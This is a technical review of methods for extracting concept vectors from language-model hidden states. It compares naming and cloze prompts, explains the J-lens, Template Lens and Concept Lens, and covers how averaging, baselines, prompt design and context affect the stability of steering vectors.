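
A regression can predict edibility perfectly from either column by using only the first number, but the cosine between "bread" and "cake" is −0.8 in the first column and 0.83 in the second. Web sentences could easily add information that a regression can ignore but that changes the cosine. In a GPT-type model, the state at "bread" draws on everything before it in the sentence, and whatever is typical of the word's surroundings remains after averaging. This information may help to predict some of the 58 features while making the cosines less like the model's choices.

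The comparison data also differ, since Tikhomirova and Wulff mostly used people's ratings and reactions, while the forced-choice data came from the models themselves. A forced-choice trial also presents the noun in an instruction, which is more like the meaning question than a sentence from a website, so the model may arrange the nouns similarly in the forced-choice trials and the meaning question.

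Averaging over sentences also works poorly for ambiguous words. If 40 of the 50 sentences containing "bat" are about sport and 10 are about animals, the average mixes the two concepts four to one and represents neither. The proportions also depend on the corpus. The meaning question doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, but a researcher can add a clarifying phrase before the word.

### The J-lens and Template Lens

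Gong and colleagues use a naming prompt to identify a concept in the hidden state of a cloze prompt. Their method, Concept Lens, extends the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Gong and colleagues compare Concept Lens with Template Lens, which the 2026 paper also introduced.

The J-lens, short for *Jacobian lens*, is a refinement of the logit lens. Instead of skipping the remaining layers, it estimates what they do to a hidden state on average. If a researcher changes the hidden state h at layer ℓ and token t slightly, the final-layer states at t and at all later tokens change as well. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over tokens and a thousand texts to get one matrix per layer:

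J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ = t and all later tokens

word scores = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) h))

U contains the vocabulary vectors, and norm is the model's final normalisation. If J(ℓ) were the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Suppose instead that the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and that the vocabulary vector for "moon" is (0, 1). If we ignore the normalisation, the logit lens gives a state of (3, 0) a score of 0 for "moon", and the J-lens gives it a score of 3. The concept was present in the state, but in a direction that only later layers translate into the word.

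Because the average includes later tokens, the J-lens picks up words that the model might eventually write, as well as the next one. On one prompt that required an intermediate step, it showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red" in successive layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens showed "Mars" only in the upper part of that range. The J-lens recovered the concept better than the logit lens on all six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept.

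The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so for BLACKMAIL it can only show fragments such as "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore also built *Template Lens*, which makes its vectors from cloze prompts. For each of roughly 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages on varied topics that ended just before the word and never contained it. The researchers averaged the last-token states of the passages for word w to get μ(w), subtracted the mean μ over all words, and multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ:

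t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The multiplication, called *whitening*, shrinks components along directions in which hidden states vary a lot in general. If the states have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, and the passages for "moon" differ from the mean by (5, 1), whitening gives (0.05, 1), ignoring λ. The second coordinate is a better sign that "moon" is coming because its difference of 1 is a full standard deviation, while the difference of 5 in the first is only half of one.

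Under standard assumptions, the result is the best linear direction for telling passages that lead to "moon" from passages that don't. Even when the input withholds the name, the vector may not represent the concept, because it could instead detect that the model is about to write the word. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this in Template Lens, which sometimes showed the answer in early layers where the J-lens would show an intermediate concept. In the final layer, Template Lens ranked the word that the model wrote next among its top ten only 67% of the time. A few irrelevant words also kept appearing near the top, and the researchers removed them from the list.

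### How Concept Lens works

Gong and colleagues study prompts with two unnamed concepts. One example describes an object that traps light with its gravity and ends just before the name of the boundary around it. The answer that fills the gap is EVENT HORIZON, but to find it the model should first infer BLACK HOLE. Concept Lens looks for this intermediate concept in four steps:

1. **Propose candidates.** The J-lens ranks vocabulary tokens for the hidden state, and "black" comes out near the top. The model then gets the cloze prompt and this first token, and completes the token in several ways, which might produce "black hole" and "black body".
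2. **Name each candidate in a carrier prompt.** The prompt begins "Remember the following concept in your mind", gives the candidate's name, and continues with an unrelated fact, that the capital of France is Paris.
3. **Subtract the background.** The hidden states come from the sentence about France. At each chosen token, the method subtracts the average state at that token over a set of calibration words, and then takes a weighted average over the tokens.
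4. **Compare.** The method ranks the candidates by how closely their vectors agree with the hidden state of the cloze prompt.

Reading the vector from the unrelated sentence avoids the word's own tokens, where its identity and spelling are most prominent. This works only if the concept is still present a few words later. Gurnee and colleagues had found that when they mentioned a concept anywhere in the prompt, the J-lens usually showed it while the model was copying an unrelated sentence.

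The formula for the vector of candidate C is:

v(C) = Σ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ)

Here hₜ(C) is the hidden state at token t of the France sentence, μₜ is the background at that token, and the weights αₜ sum to 1. Suppose the state at "capital" is (6, 2) after "black hole" and (5, 2) on average, and the state at "Paris" is (3, 8) after "black hole" and (1, 8) on average. The differences are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and with equal weights the vector is (1.5, 0). Subtracting the background removes what the model represents about France and Paris, because that is the same for every candidate. Gong and colleagues set the weights and backgrounds with 300 single-token words that they didn't use in later tests.

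They apply the J-lens matrix and the model's final normalisation to both the candidate's vector and the cloze prompt's hidden state. For a given hidden state, the score ranks candidates by the cosine between the two results, so it compares the effects the vectors would have on the model's output. If the candidate's vector and the hidden state come from different layers, they calculate a vector at the cloze prompt's layer that has nearly the same effect as the candidate's. The ranking also includes single vocabulary tokens, so "black hole" ranks first only if it scores higher than "black" and every other token, as well as the other candidates.

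### How well it reads cloze prompts

Gong and colleagues first checked whether the carrier prompt preserves the identity of a word. They took 500 single-token words, split each into two tokens ("airport" into "air" and "port"), built vectors from the split versions, and found the nearest of the 500 original J-lens directions. It was the correct one in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 66.8% when they used only the first fragment or averaged the two. The vector thus represents more than the fragments. But because the reference direction is the one that leads the model to say "airport", the test can't distinguish a vector for the word from a vector for the concept.

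GPT-5.5 wrote the 2,400 cloze prompts for the main test, in 1,200 pairs. The intermediate concept's name is two to four tokens long and never appears in the prompt. The two prompts in a pair call for the same kind of fact about different concepts. A method succeeded if it ranked the intended concept in the top ten at any layer within a range chosen beforehand, such as layers 4 to 29 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Random rankings would succeed in fewer than 0.1% of cases, so checking many layers doesn't explain the results.

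The table shows averages over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens that works better in early layers.

| Method | Concept in top ten | Same, with the right concept added to the candidates | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 36.6% | 89.0% | 39.8% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54.5% | 89.9% | 41.5% |
| Template Lens | 21.7% | 74.0% | 5.0% |

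Most failures in the first column occurred because the right concept wasn't among the candidates. Template Lens used a fixed list of 38,400 concepts that contained only 25.7% of the intended ones, so its score could not exceed 25.7%. Concept Lens often failed to propose the right name. When the researchers supplied the right name, all three success rates rose to between 74% and 90%, with Concept Lens about 15 points ahead. But a Template Lens vector still competed with every concept on the fixed list, while a Concept Lens vector competed with far fewer. The scores therefore don't show that naming prompts produce better vectors than cloze prompts do.

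Concept Lens could also succeed without using the hidden state much, because the model is given the text of the cloze prompt when it proposes candidates. Gong and colleagues tested this on pairs where the method had proposed both intended concepts. They kept the candidates and their vectors but swapped in the hidden state from the other prompt in the pair. The share of concepts in the top ten fell from 71.1% to 0.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and also dropped greatly in the other models, so the ranking does depend on the hidden state.

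Concepts whose names begin with the same token were harder to tell apart. For 37 pairs of such concepts, the researchers checked whether each prompt's state favoured its own concept over the other. Both prompts passed in 19 to 26 of the pairs, depending on the model. This is well above zero, which is what the first token alone would score because both names share it, but far below the near-perfect score on split words.

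The wording of the cloze prompt mattered as well. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of the prompts in three forms, all ending with a request to give only the answer:

| Form, with the J-lens | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct question | 30.6% | 56.3% | 0.3% |
| The description first, then the request | 33.3% | 53.2% | 4.2% |
| An explicit instruction to use the description | 43.1% | 43.0% | 1.5% |

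The prompt form that worked best for Llama worked worst for Gemma. Qwen had reached 31.5% on the full set with the original wording, so the new ending seems to have removed most of the signal. Gong and colleagues suggest that Qwen may not consistently form the intermediate concept under these prompts. The concept could also be present at another token. Either way, failing to find a concept with one wording is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

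### Swapping one concept for another

If a vector from a naming prompt stands for something the model uses, putting it into the hidden states of a cloze prompt should change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues showed this for Template Lens with a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer. Replacing the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

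Gong and colleagues ran such swaps on all their pairs. They removed the part of the hidden states that lay along the original concept's vector and added the other concept's vector, at a strength measured in the other prompt. A swap succeeded if the other prompt's answer entered the top ten next tokens and the original answer dropped out. With Concept Lens, the success rate ranged from 15.7% in Qwen3.6-27B to 59.4% in Llama-3.3-70B. With random directions of the same size, it was at most 1.6%.

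This is the strongest evidence in the study that the two kinds of prompt have something in common. The vector for BLACK HOLE comes from a sentence about France that follows the name, while the cloze prompt contains only a description. Swapping that vector in for the inferred concept can still change what the model concludes. In many trials it doesn't, however, and when it does, the cause could be associations between the two concepts' names and the two answers.

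Only 1.4% to 9.8% of Template Lens swaps succeeded, but this is weak evidence about cloze prompts. Gurnee and colleagues reported that their Template Lens swaps worked about equally well for short and long names, though with different models, prompts and criteria. Whitening may have contributed to the low success rate. In the "moon" example, the states differed from the mean by (5, 1), but the whitened vector was (0.05, 1). That direction is good for recognising the concept, but adding it changes almost only the second number, while the real difference was mostly in the first. A fair comparison of the prompts would build both sets of vectors the same way.

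### Choosing between naming and cloze prompts

A naming prompt is the practical choice for a large vocabulary of unambiguous words, and for steering experiments where the vector only has to make the model write about a concept such as bread. "Tell me about {word}" has an advantage in these experiments because the state is taken where the model is about to use the concept. Averaged sentences suit studies of how people rate or process words, because they preserve information about usage. For comparing words by cosine, the meaning question takes less compute and, on the forced-choice evidence, works somewhat better. The carrier prompt suits names with several tokens, especially for recognising the concept in another hidden state.

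Cloze prompts are worth the extra work when the claim is about the concept itself. Only they can show whether two descriptions that share no words lead the model to the same representation, and they can separate the two meanings of "bat" without using the word. They also work for concepts that have a clear description but no established name, if the researcher has another way to check what the model inferred.

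None of the studies compared here measures the similarity between a cloze vector and a naming vector for the same concept. Concept Lens comes close, but it scores the vectors' effects on the output and tests whether swaps work. The 2024 reverse dictionary study compared the states at the arrow and at the word alone, but only by how well each identified an object's category. Two sets of vectors could do equally well on that task and still point in different directions, so a researcher who wants to replace a cloze vector with a naming vector has to compare the two directly, in the same model and at the relevant layer.

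## Combining several prompts into one concept vector

The hidden state from a single cloze prompt reflects the prompt's wording as well as the target concept, so researchers usually average the states from several prompts for each concept. How much this reduces the effect of wording depends on the number of prompts and on whether all concepts used the same templates.

### Template effects and concept effects

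Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each hidden state into an overall mean, an effect of the token's position, an effect of the text it comes from, and a remainder. This has the form of a two-way analysis of variance, which statisticians use when two factors influence the same measurement. For cloze prompts, the two factors are the template t and the concept c:

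h(c, t) = m + a(t) + b(c) + r(c, t)

- m is the mean of all the states.
- a(t), the template effect, is how far the states from template t lie from m, averaged over the concepts.
- b(c), the concept effect, is how far the states for concept c lie from m, averaged over the templates.
- r(c, t) is the remainder, which contains interaction and noise.

Interaction means that a template affects some concepts differently from others. For example, a template about a thing's uses suits BRIDGE better than MOON. A model produces practically the same state each time it runs the same prompt, so the noise comes from incidental differences in wording, such as whether a description mentions water.

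Suppose, again with invented numbers, that m is (10, 10) and the concept effects are (1, 0) for MOON and (−1, 0) for BREAD. A definition template adds (0, 4), a scene template adds (0, −4), and the remainder is zero.

| | Definition | Scene | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOON | (11, 14) | (11, 6) | (11, 10) |
| BREAD | (9, 14) | (9, 6) | (9, 10) |

If MOON has only a definition prompt and BREAD only a scene prompt, their vectors differ by (11, 14) − (9, 6) = (2, 8). The difference between the templates accounts for 64 of the 68 units of squared length, or 94%. If both concepts go through both templates, their mean vectors differ by (2, 0), which is the difference between the concept effects.

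Adding more prompts doesn't fix the unbalanced design. With a hundred definitions of MOON and a hundred scenes for BREAD, the difference is still (2, 8). Mean-centring doesn't help either, because it turns the two states into (1, 4) and (−1, −4), which still differ by (2, 8).

Even in a balanced design, the average includes anything that accompanies the concept in every template. If all the prompts for MOON mention the night, the average contains part of the representation of NIGHT. If all the prompts lead to the same next token, the average also contains whatever makes that token likely.

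Descriptions are harder to balance than templates. Every concept can go through the same template, but "Earth's natural satellite" describes only the moon, so the accidents of this description can't cancel between concepts. They only shrink as the number of descriptions grows. Suppose that these accidents have a variance of 1.2 and the rest of the remainder has a variance of 0.6. Both of the following designs use twelve prompts:

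- One description in twelve templates: 1.2/1 + 0.6/12 = 1.25
- Four descriptions in three templates each: 1.2/4 + 0.6/12 = 0.35

The reverse dictionary uses the same template for every concept, so differences between its vectors don't come from the template, but each vector depends on a single description.

### What an unbalanced set does to a real vector

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created such an imbalance on purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, sorted the instructions into five topics and built two equally sized sets of examples. One set kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the other came from a single topic. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the mean over all concepts from that concept's mean.

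The vectors from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so the topic made up about 72% of their squared length. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.565 with the balanced set and 0.306 with the skewed set. Removing the topic's direction from the skewed set's vectors raised the score to 0.583.

Researchers often don't know which unwanted topic is present. Xenos and colleagues therefore propose keeping only the vector's components in directions where the target concept's states vary more around the common mean than the other concepts' states do. This reduced the cosine with the topic to 0.071, and the score was 0.543. They averaged the states over all tokens of a prompt, so the topic's share could be larger or smaller in last-token states.

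Removing a known direction also removes any part of the concept effect that lies along it. Song and Zhong found that the effects of position and text were almost at right angles in GPT-2 (average cosines of 0.04 to 0.05), but less so in Llama 2 (0.19 to 0.32). Template and concept effects could overlap in the same way. This overlap doesn't matter if every concept is used with every template, because the template effects then cancel whatever their direction.

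### Formulas for the concept vector

The *plain mean* over T templates is the simplest combination:

mean(c) = (h(c, 1) + h(c, 2) + … + h(c, T)) / T

Subtracting a baseline removes m, the part common to all states:

v(c) = mean(c) − baseline

The baseline can be the mean over all concepts in the study, as in mean-centring, or the mean over a separate list, such as the 50 unrelated words that Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used in *Detecting the Disturbance*. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* recommends subtracting a general mean when a concept has no obvious opposite, as is true of MOON and most other objects.

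The choice of baseline affects what the vector represents. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vector for calm. If the baseline is the mean of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, the vector largely points from unpleasant to pleasant. Adding emotions to the list also changes the vector. The paper therefore subtracts a named opposite, such as anxiety, instead of the mean. A study of objects has no opposites to subtract, but it can publish its list of concepts along with the vectors.

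When a concept does have an opposite, researchers mostly use the *difference of means* over n pairs of prompts:

v = ((h₁⁺ − h₁⁻) + … + (hₙ⁺ − hₙ⁻)) / n

Here h⁺ is the state for a prompt that expresses the concept, and h⁻ is the state for the other prompt in the pair. Activation Addition uses a single pair, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages the last-token differences of many pairs, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs for each behaviour. The two prompts in a pair come from the same text and template, but one expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it.

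The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so the arithmetic doesn't require pairs. Pairs are useful because they guarantee that both sides contain the same topics and templates. One concept vector can also serve as the baseline for another. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) made vectors for concepts such as icy water and boiling water from 72 contrastive prompts each, then subtracted one vector from the other to cancel whatever the two have in common.

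### Principal components of the differences

Instead of averaging the differences, some methods take their first principal component (the direction of greatest variation), as *Representation Engineering* did for honesty. Most software for principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean first, which can change the result. Suppose two pairs have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose mean is (2, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is (0, 1), which captures only how the two pairs differ. Without this subtraction, the first component is (1, 0), the direction they share.

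For differences d with mean d̄, the matrix that PCA works on without the subtraction is

average of d dᵀ = covariance of d + d̄ d̄ᵀ

The shared difference determines the first principal component only if it is large enough compared with the variation between pairs. For example, if two pairs have differences of (2, 3) and (2, −3), the first component is (0, 1) even without subtracting the mean, while the mean difference is (2, 0).

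Two common methods keep the software from removing the shared difference. One variant in *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its states, which leaves d/2 and −d/2 for every pair and makes the overall mean zero. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) instead multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random, which brings the mean close to zero if there are many pairs.

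A principal component also has no sign, since v and −v fit the data equally well. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) therefore uses labelled examples to decide which of the two directions represents the concept. The difference of means avoids both complications. In Xenos and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-9B, it also beat their version of the *Representation Engineering* method in all four domains, from 84.8 against 79.9 for truthfulness to 78.9 against 78.4 for emotions. It is the better default unless there is a specific reason to expect the shared difference to lie along the direction of greatest variation.

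### Dropping and weighting prompts

A prompt that the model completes with the wrong word should not count towards the average. But dropping it for only one concept makes the design unbalanced again. If the scene prompt for MOON fails in the example above, the mean for MOON is (11, 14) and the mean for BREAD is (9, 10), so their difference is now (2, 4).

One solution is to drop the scene prompt for BREAD as well. This quickly becomes wasteful with hundreds of concepts, because almost every template will fail for some of them. The alternative is to subtract each template's own mean from its states before averaging:

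v(c) = average over the remaining templates of (h(c, t) − mean of template t)

If no prompts are missing, subtracting each template's mean across concepts before averaging the prompts gives exactly the same vectors as subtracting the overall mean afterwards. If a template works for 290 of 300 concepts, its mean hardly changes, so the template effect still cancels almost completely.

Relabelling is another way to deal with wrong answers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) groups its last-token states by the labels the model predicts, even when they are wrong, because it studies what the model treats as valid or plausible. With cloze prompts, if the model completed a YEAST prompt with "flour", the state would count towards FLOUR. This is riskier with hundreds of concepts than with two labels, since "flour" may be only slightly more probable than several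 other completions.

A milder alternative to dropping prompts is to weight each one by the probability of the target's name. If these weights differ between concepts, part of the template effect comes back. Subtracting the template means before weighting prevents this too. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) applies a linear transformation to the differences between paired prompts and scales them to equal length before adding them up, so that one pair with an unusually large difference doesn't dominate the result.

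### Different prompts and mere paraphrases

Averaging over more prompts doesn't always give a better vector. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2024) started from PromptEOL, the one-word summary prompt, in *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models*. With this prompt, the model's most likely next tokens for a sentence praising a film included "I", "a" and "the". They suspected that one general prompt misses parts of a sentence's meaning.

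The MetaEOL method puts a task before the request for one word. The task is to classify the text, judge its sentiment, find a paraphrase or extract information. GPT-4 wrote two prompts for each task, and the sentence's vector is the average of the last token's final-layer states across all eight prompts. For the film sentence, the classification prompt made "Culture" likely, the sentiment prompt "positive", and the paraphrase prompt "intelligent" and "clever".

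Lei and colleagues compared the cosines between sentence vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences are. The table gives the rank correlation for Llama 2 7B, averaged over seven datasets and multiplied by 100.

| Prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| PromptEOL | 70.03 |
| PromptEOL with seven paraphrases, averaged | 62.72 |
| Sentiment prompts only | 67.06 |
| Classification prompts only | 70.92 |
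| Information extraction prompts only | 72.06 |
| Paraphrase prompts only | 73.03 |
| All eight MetaEOL prompts, averaged | 75.96 |

Averaging all four tasks scored higher than any single task, so the tasks seem to contribute different information. Joining the eight states end to end scored 74.99, slightly lower than averaging them, and taking the largest value in each coordinate scored 72.03.

The drop from 70.03 to 62.72 with paraphrases is surprising because averaging should reduce noise. Some of the paraphrases were probably worse prompts than the original, perhaps because they made a stop word or the start of a longer phrase more likely. A plain average gives them as much weight as the better ones. The template effects were the same for every sentence, but without mean-centring they could still distort the cosines. Whatever the cause, a researcher should test each template separately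 before adding it to the average.

MetaEOL depends much less on the exact choice of prompts. When Lei and colleagues changed the instruction to GPT-4 so that it wrote entirely new prompts, the score averaged 76.17, with a standard deviation of 1.06.

The four tasks don't all suit concept vectors. Sentiment is part of what a film review means, but it's not clear that a vector for BREAD should include whether people like bread. For a concept, the equivalent of using different tasks is to identify it in different ways, such as by what it looks like, what people do with it and where they find it. Each brings its own associations, which partly average out, while the concept stays the same.

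### When one average mixes two concepts

The average is useful only if the states share a common component. A farm prompt and a kitchen prompt can both lead to "chicken", but the word means the bird in the farm prompt and the meat in the kitchen prompt. The farm state may lie near DUCK and the kitchen state near BEEF, in which case their average represents neither sense well. This appears in the decomposition as a large interaction between template and concept.

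A researcher can test whether a concept needs more than one vector by comparing averages of equal size. Suppose CHICKEN has six farm prompts and six kitchen prompts. After mean-centring, two averages of three farm prompts each have a cosine of 0.7, as do two averages of three kitchen prompts. The concept needs two vectors if an average of three farm prompts and an average of three kitchen prompts have a cosine of only 0.2, but one vector is enough if that cosine is 0.65. The sizes have to match because averages of few prompts have lower cosines with each other than averages of many, even when they represent the same thing.

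Dumas and colleagues found that the model still translated correctly when they patched in a state averaged over several languages. They also patched such averages into a prompt that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to reference definitions as those it wrote when it saw the word, and slightly closer than those it wrote from a single language's state. The same method could help show whether the averaged vector for CHICKEN mixes two concepts. It probably does if the model describes the vector as a bird in one run and a dish in the next.

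### How many prompts an average needs

The best data on this question come from stories, not cloze prompts. For each of 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, Scherbakov and colleagues used two language models to write 1,000 matched pairs of stories. One story in each pair shows a concept, such as honesty, and the other shows its opposite in the same setup. The story pairs cover every combination of five languages, ten genres and the two models, with ten setups for each combination.

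They ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b, averaged the hidden states over each story's tokens (leaving out the first 50), and took the difference of means. With only 8 stories per side, the vectors classified new stories well. Their AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, where AUROC is the chance that a random story showing the concept scores higher than a random story showing its opposite. But two vectors from independent sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93, and for two halves of the full set it was 0.994 to 0.995.

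A simple formula explains most of this pattern. (The derivation and the fit are the author's own calculation, not that of Scherbakov and colleagues.) Let d be the difference between the concept and its opposite over all possible stories. Each story adds an error, and averaging N stories per side leaves an error with a squared length of s²/N. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly at right angles to each other and to d. The dot product of two independent averages is therefore about |d|², and the squared length of each is about |d|² + s²/N:

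cosine ≈ |d|² / (|d|² + s²/N) = N / (N + k), where k = s² / |d|²

The constant k is the number of stories at which two independent vectors have a cosine of 0.5. At N = 8, k = 8 × (1 − cosine) / cosine, so cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 give values of k from about 9 to 12.5. The table compares the predictions from these values with the measurements.

| Stories per side | Measured cosine | Predicted from N = 8 |
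|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 (quarters) | 0.988–0.990 | 0.952–0.965 |
| 500 (halves) | 0.994–0.995 | 0.976–0.982 |

The formula predicts the 128-story figure, but for the quarters and halves it predicts about four times the measured disagreement. This is probably because Scherbakov and colleagues sampled the stories differently. For the vectors from 8 and 128 stories, they drew the stories for each side independently, but for the quarters and halves they kept each story with its partner. The effects of the shared setup then cancel, which makes k smaller. Fitting k to the quarters gives 2.5 to 3, which predicts exactly the 0.994 to 0.995 that they measured for the halves. By this estimate, matching the stories helps about as much as using four times as many.

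The formula also shows that a common way of measuring stability can overstate it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from smaller sets of pairs with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. But the smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs, so their vectors shared some of the reference vector's errors. If the errors behave as assumed above, a cosine of 0.9 with 100 pairs corresponds to only about 0.76 between vectors from two independent sets of 100.

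Averaging more prompts can make the vector shorter but better, because the squared length of the average, |d|² + s²/N, includes the remaining error, s²/N, which shrinks as N grows. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that with more examples, the difference between the positive and negative means shrank but steering improved. The length of a vector is therefore a poor measure of how clearly the prompts bring out a concept.

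### What agreement between halves can miss

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade et al., 2026) measured how well two halves of a dataset agreed on the direction from annoyed to pleased messages, using last-token states from three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama. The dataset had 60 pairs of messages on 15 topics, and all the pairs on a topic always went in the same half. Otherwise, the halves could agree just because they shared topics.

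The cosine between halves was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and only 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. The 0.10 was for the smallest Gemma model, yet a classifier trained at the same layer identified the sentiment of 62.5% of the test messages. So the layer contained information about sentiment, even though the difference of means did not give a stable direction for it.

High agreement can also be misleading. When Said and colleagues averaged the states over all tokens of AfroLlama's Yoruba messages, the layer with the best agreement had a cosine of 0.943 between halves. But that layer's direction had a cosine of 0.997 with the direction from short to long sentences, so the agreement reflected sentence length. The same could happen with cloze prompts if abstract concepts have longer descriptions than objects.

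In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, vectors were also slower to stabilise when the stories on both sides used similar words, as they did for truthfulness and lying. When vectors stabilise quickly, it may therefore be partly because the two sides use clearly different words.

### Changing the format around the same text

Scherbakov and colleagues put the same stories into five formats: the story alone, the story after a heading that names both concepts, the story as a user's message, the story as a chat model's reply, and the story as a reply to a request that names both concepts. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from different formats had average cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.97.

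The remaining shift was largely shared across concepts. Ten directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the change between formats, compared with less than 1% expected from random changes. Vectors about the manner of a text, such as verbosity or stating one's assumptions, moved most, and vectors about content or emotion, such as comforting against tormenting, moved least. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that a new format changes the register of the text.

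Subtracting one side from the other would already have cancelled a uniform format effect. This shift is therefore an interaction between format and concept, even though it mostly runs along the same few directions. Mean-centring the final vectors can remove only the part of the shift that is equal for all concepts.

Cloze prompts may not produce such high cosines. The stories are hundreds of words long, and the average includes only tokens well after the beginning. A cloze prompt has perhaps ten or twenty words, and its state comes from the last token, where the template has the most influence. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) found that the task and the current token together explained most of the variance in hidden states late in a context.

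### A procedure for cloze prompts

Suppose that a study has 300 concepts. It could combine the prompts as follows:

1. Write six descriptions of each concept, with as few important words in common as possible, and four templates that work for all the concepts. Avoid systematic differences in length or grammar between categories.
2. Put every description into every template, which makes 24 prompts per concept. Run each in a fresh context and drop the ones that the model completes with a wrong word.
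3. Set one template aside. At each layer, subtract each remaining template's mean from its states, then average over templates and descriptions.
4. Split the descriptions of each concept into two groups of three, make a vector from each group, and report the cosine between the two. Repeat this for all ten possible splits.
5. Make vectors from the template that was set aside, subtract their mean, and compare them with the vectors from the other three.

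Step 4 has to split the prompts by description, so that all prompts with the same description go in the same half. If "Earth's natural satellite" appears in both halves in different templates, the halves will agree partly because they share that description. The halves in Said and colleagues' work would have had the same problem if they had shared topics.

The result also shows whether six descriptions are enough. If the halves have a cosine of 0.6, then k = 3 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 2, and two vectors each made from six descriptions should have a cosine of about 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take 18 descriptions. This assumes the new descriptions are as varied and as good as the old ones, which becomes harder as the obvious ways to describe a concept run out.

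Step 5 can use a comparison from *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), which extracts directions separately for each family of templates. It checks that directions for the same concept under different templates are more similar than directions for different concepts under the same template. A study of 300 concepts can also report how often a concept's vector is closest to the same concept's vector under the new template.

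The new template should also use its own descriptions in at least part of this test, because reusing descriptions makes the test easier to pass. The study should report the cosines as well as any classification score, because classification can be nearly perfect while the direction still depends on which model wrote the text. When Scherbakov and colleagues made vectors from stories written by one model and tested them on stories written by another, the AUROC was at least 0.993, but the cosine between the vectors from the two sets of stories was only about 0.87.

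## How the surrounding context changes the extracted state

A cloze prompt may follow an instruction, a list of facts or a whole conversation, and attention can carry information from any of these to the last token. This context can shift all the concept representations in the same way, leaving MOON as close to PLANET as before, or rearrange them so that MOON ends up closer to something else. In the reverse dictionary, changing the demonstrations left the arrangement nearly intact. Changing the question, or adding context that contradicts what the model learned in training, can have a much larger effect.

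### Shifts, turns and stretches

Suppose the first number in a state reflects whether an animal lives in water and the second reflects whether it is dangerous. The table uses invented numbers. Its first row shows four states from prompts about habitats, and the other rows show how three kinds of change would affect them.

| Change | SHARK | DOLPHIN | TIGER | SHEEP | Nearest to SHARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
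| None | (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (−2, 0.5) | (−2, −0.5) | DOLPHIN |
| Shift by (5, 5) | (7, 5.5) | (7, 4.5) | (3, 5.5) | (3, 4.5) | DOLPHIN |
| Quarter turn | (−0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (−0.5, −2) | (0.5, −2) | DOLPHIN |
| First number × ¼, second × 4 | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | (−0.5, 2) | (−0.5, −2) | TIGER |

Mean-centring undoes the shift completely. The quarter turn leaves every distance unchanged, so RSA would show no difference between the two contexts. But the cosine between SHARK's vectors before and after the turn is 0, and mean-centring doesn't help because the mean hasn't moved. Vectors from two contexts can therefore have the same arrangement without being comparable with each other. Only the stretch in the last row changes which animals are neighbours, as a context about danger might.

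In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how much each kind of change contributes when the question about a text changes. One of their datasets has 1,920 short stories that combine eight emotions with eight topics. They ran each story with "What topic is this text about?" and then with "What emotion does this text express?", and took the last-token states from OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They also tested three models that accept images.

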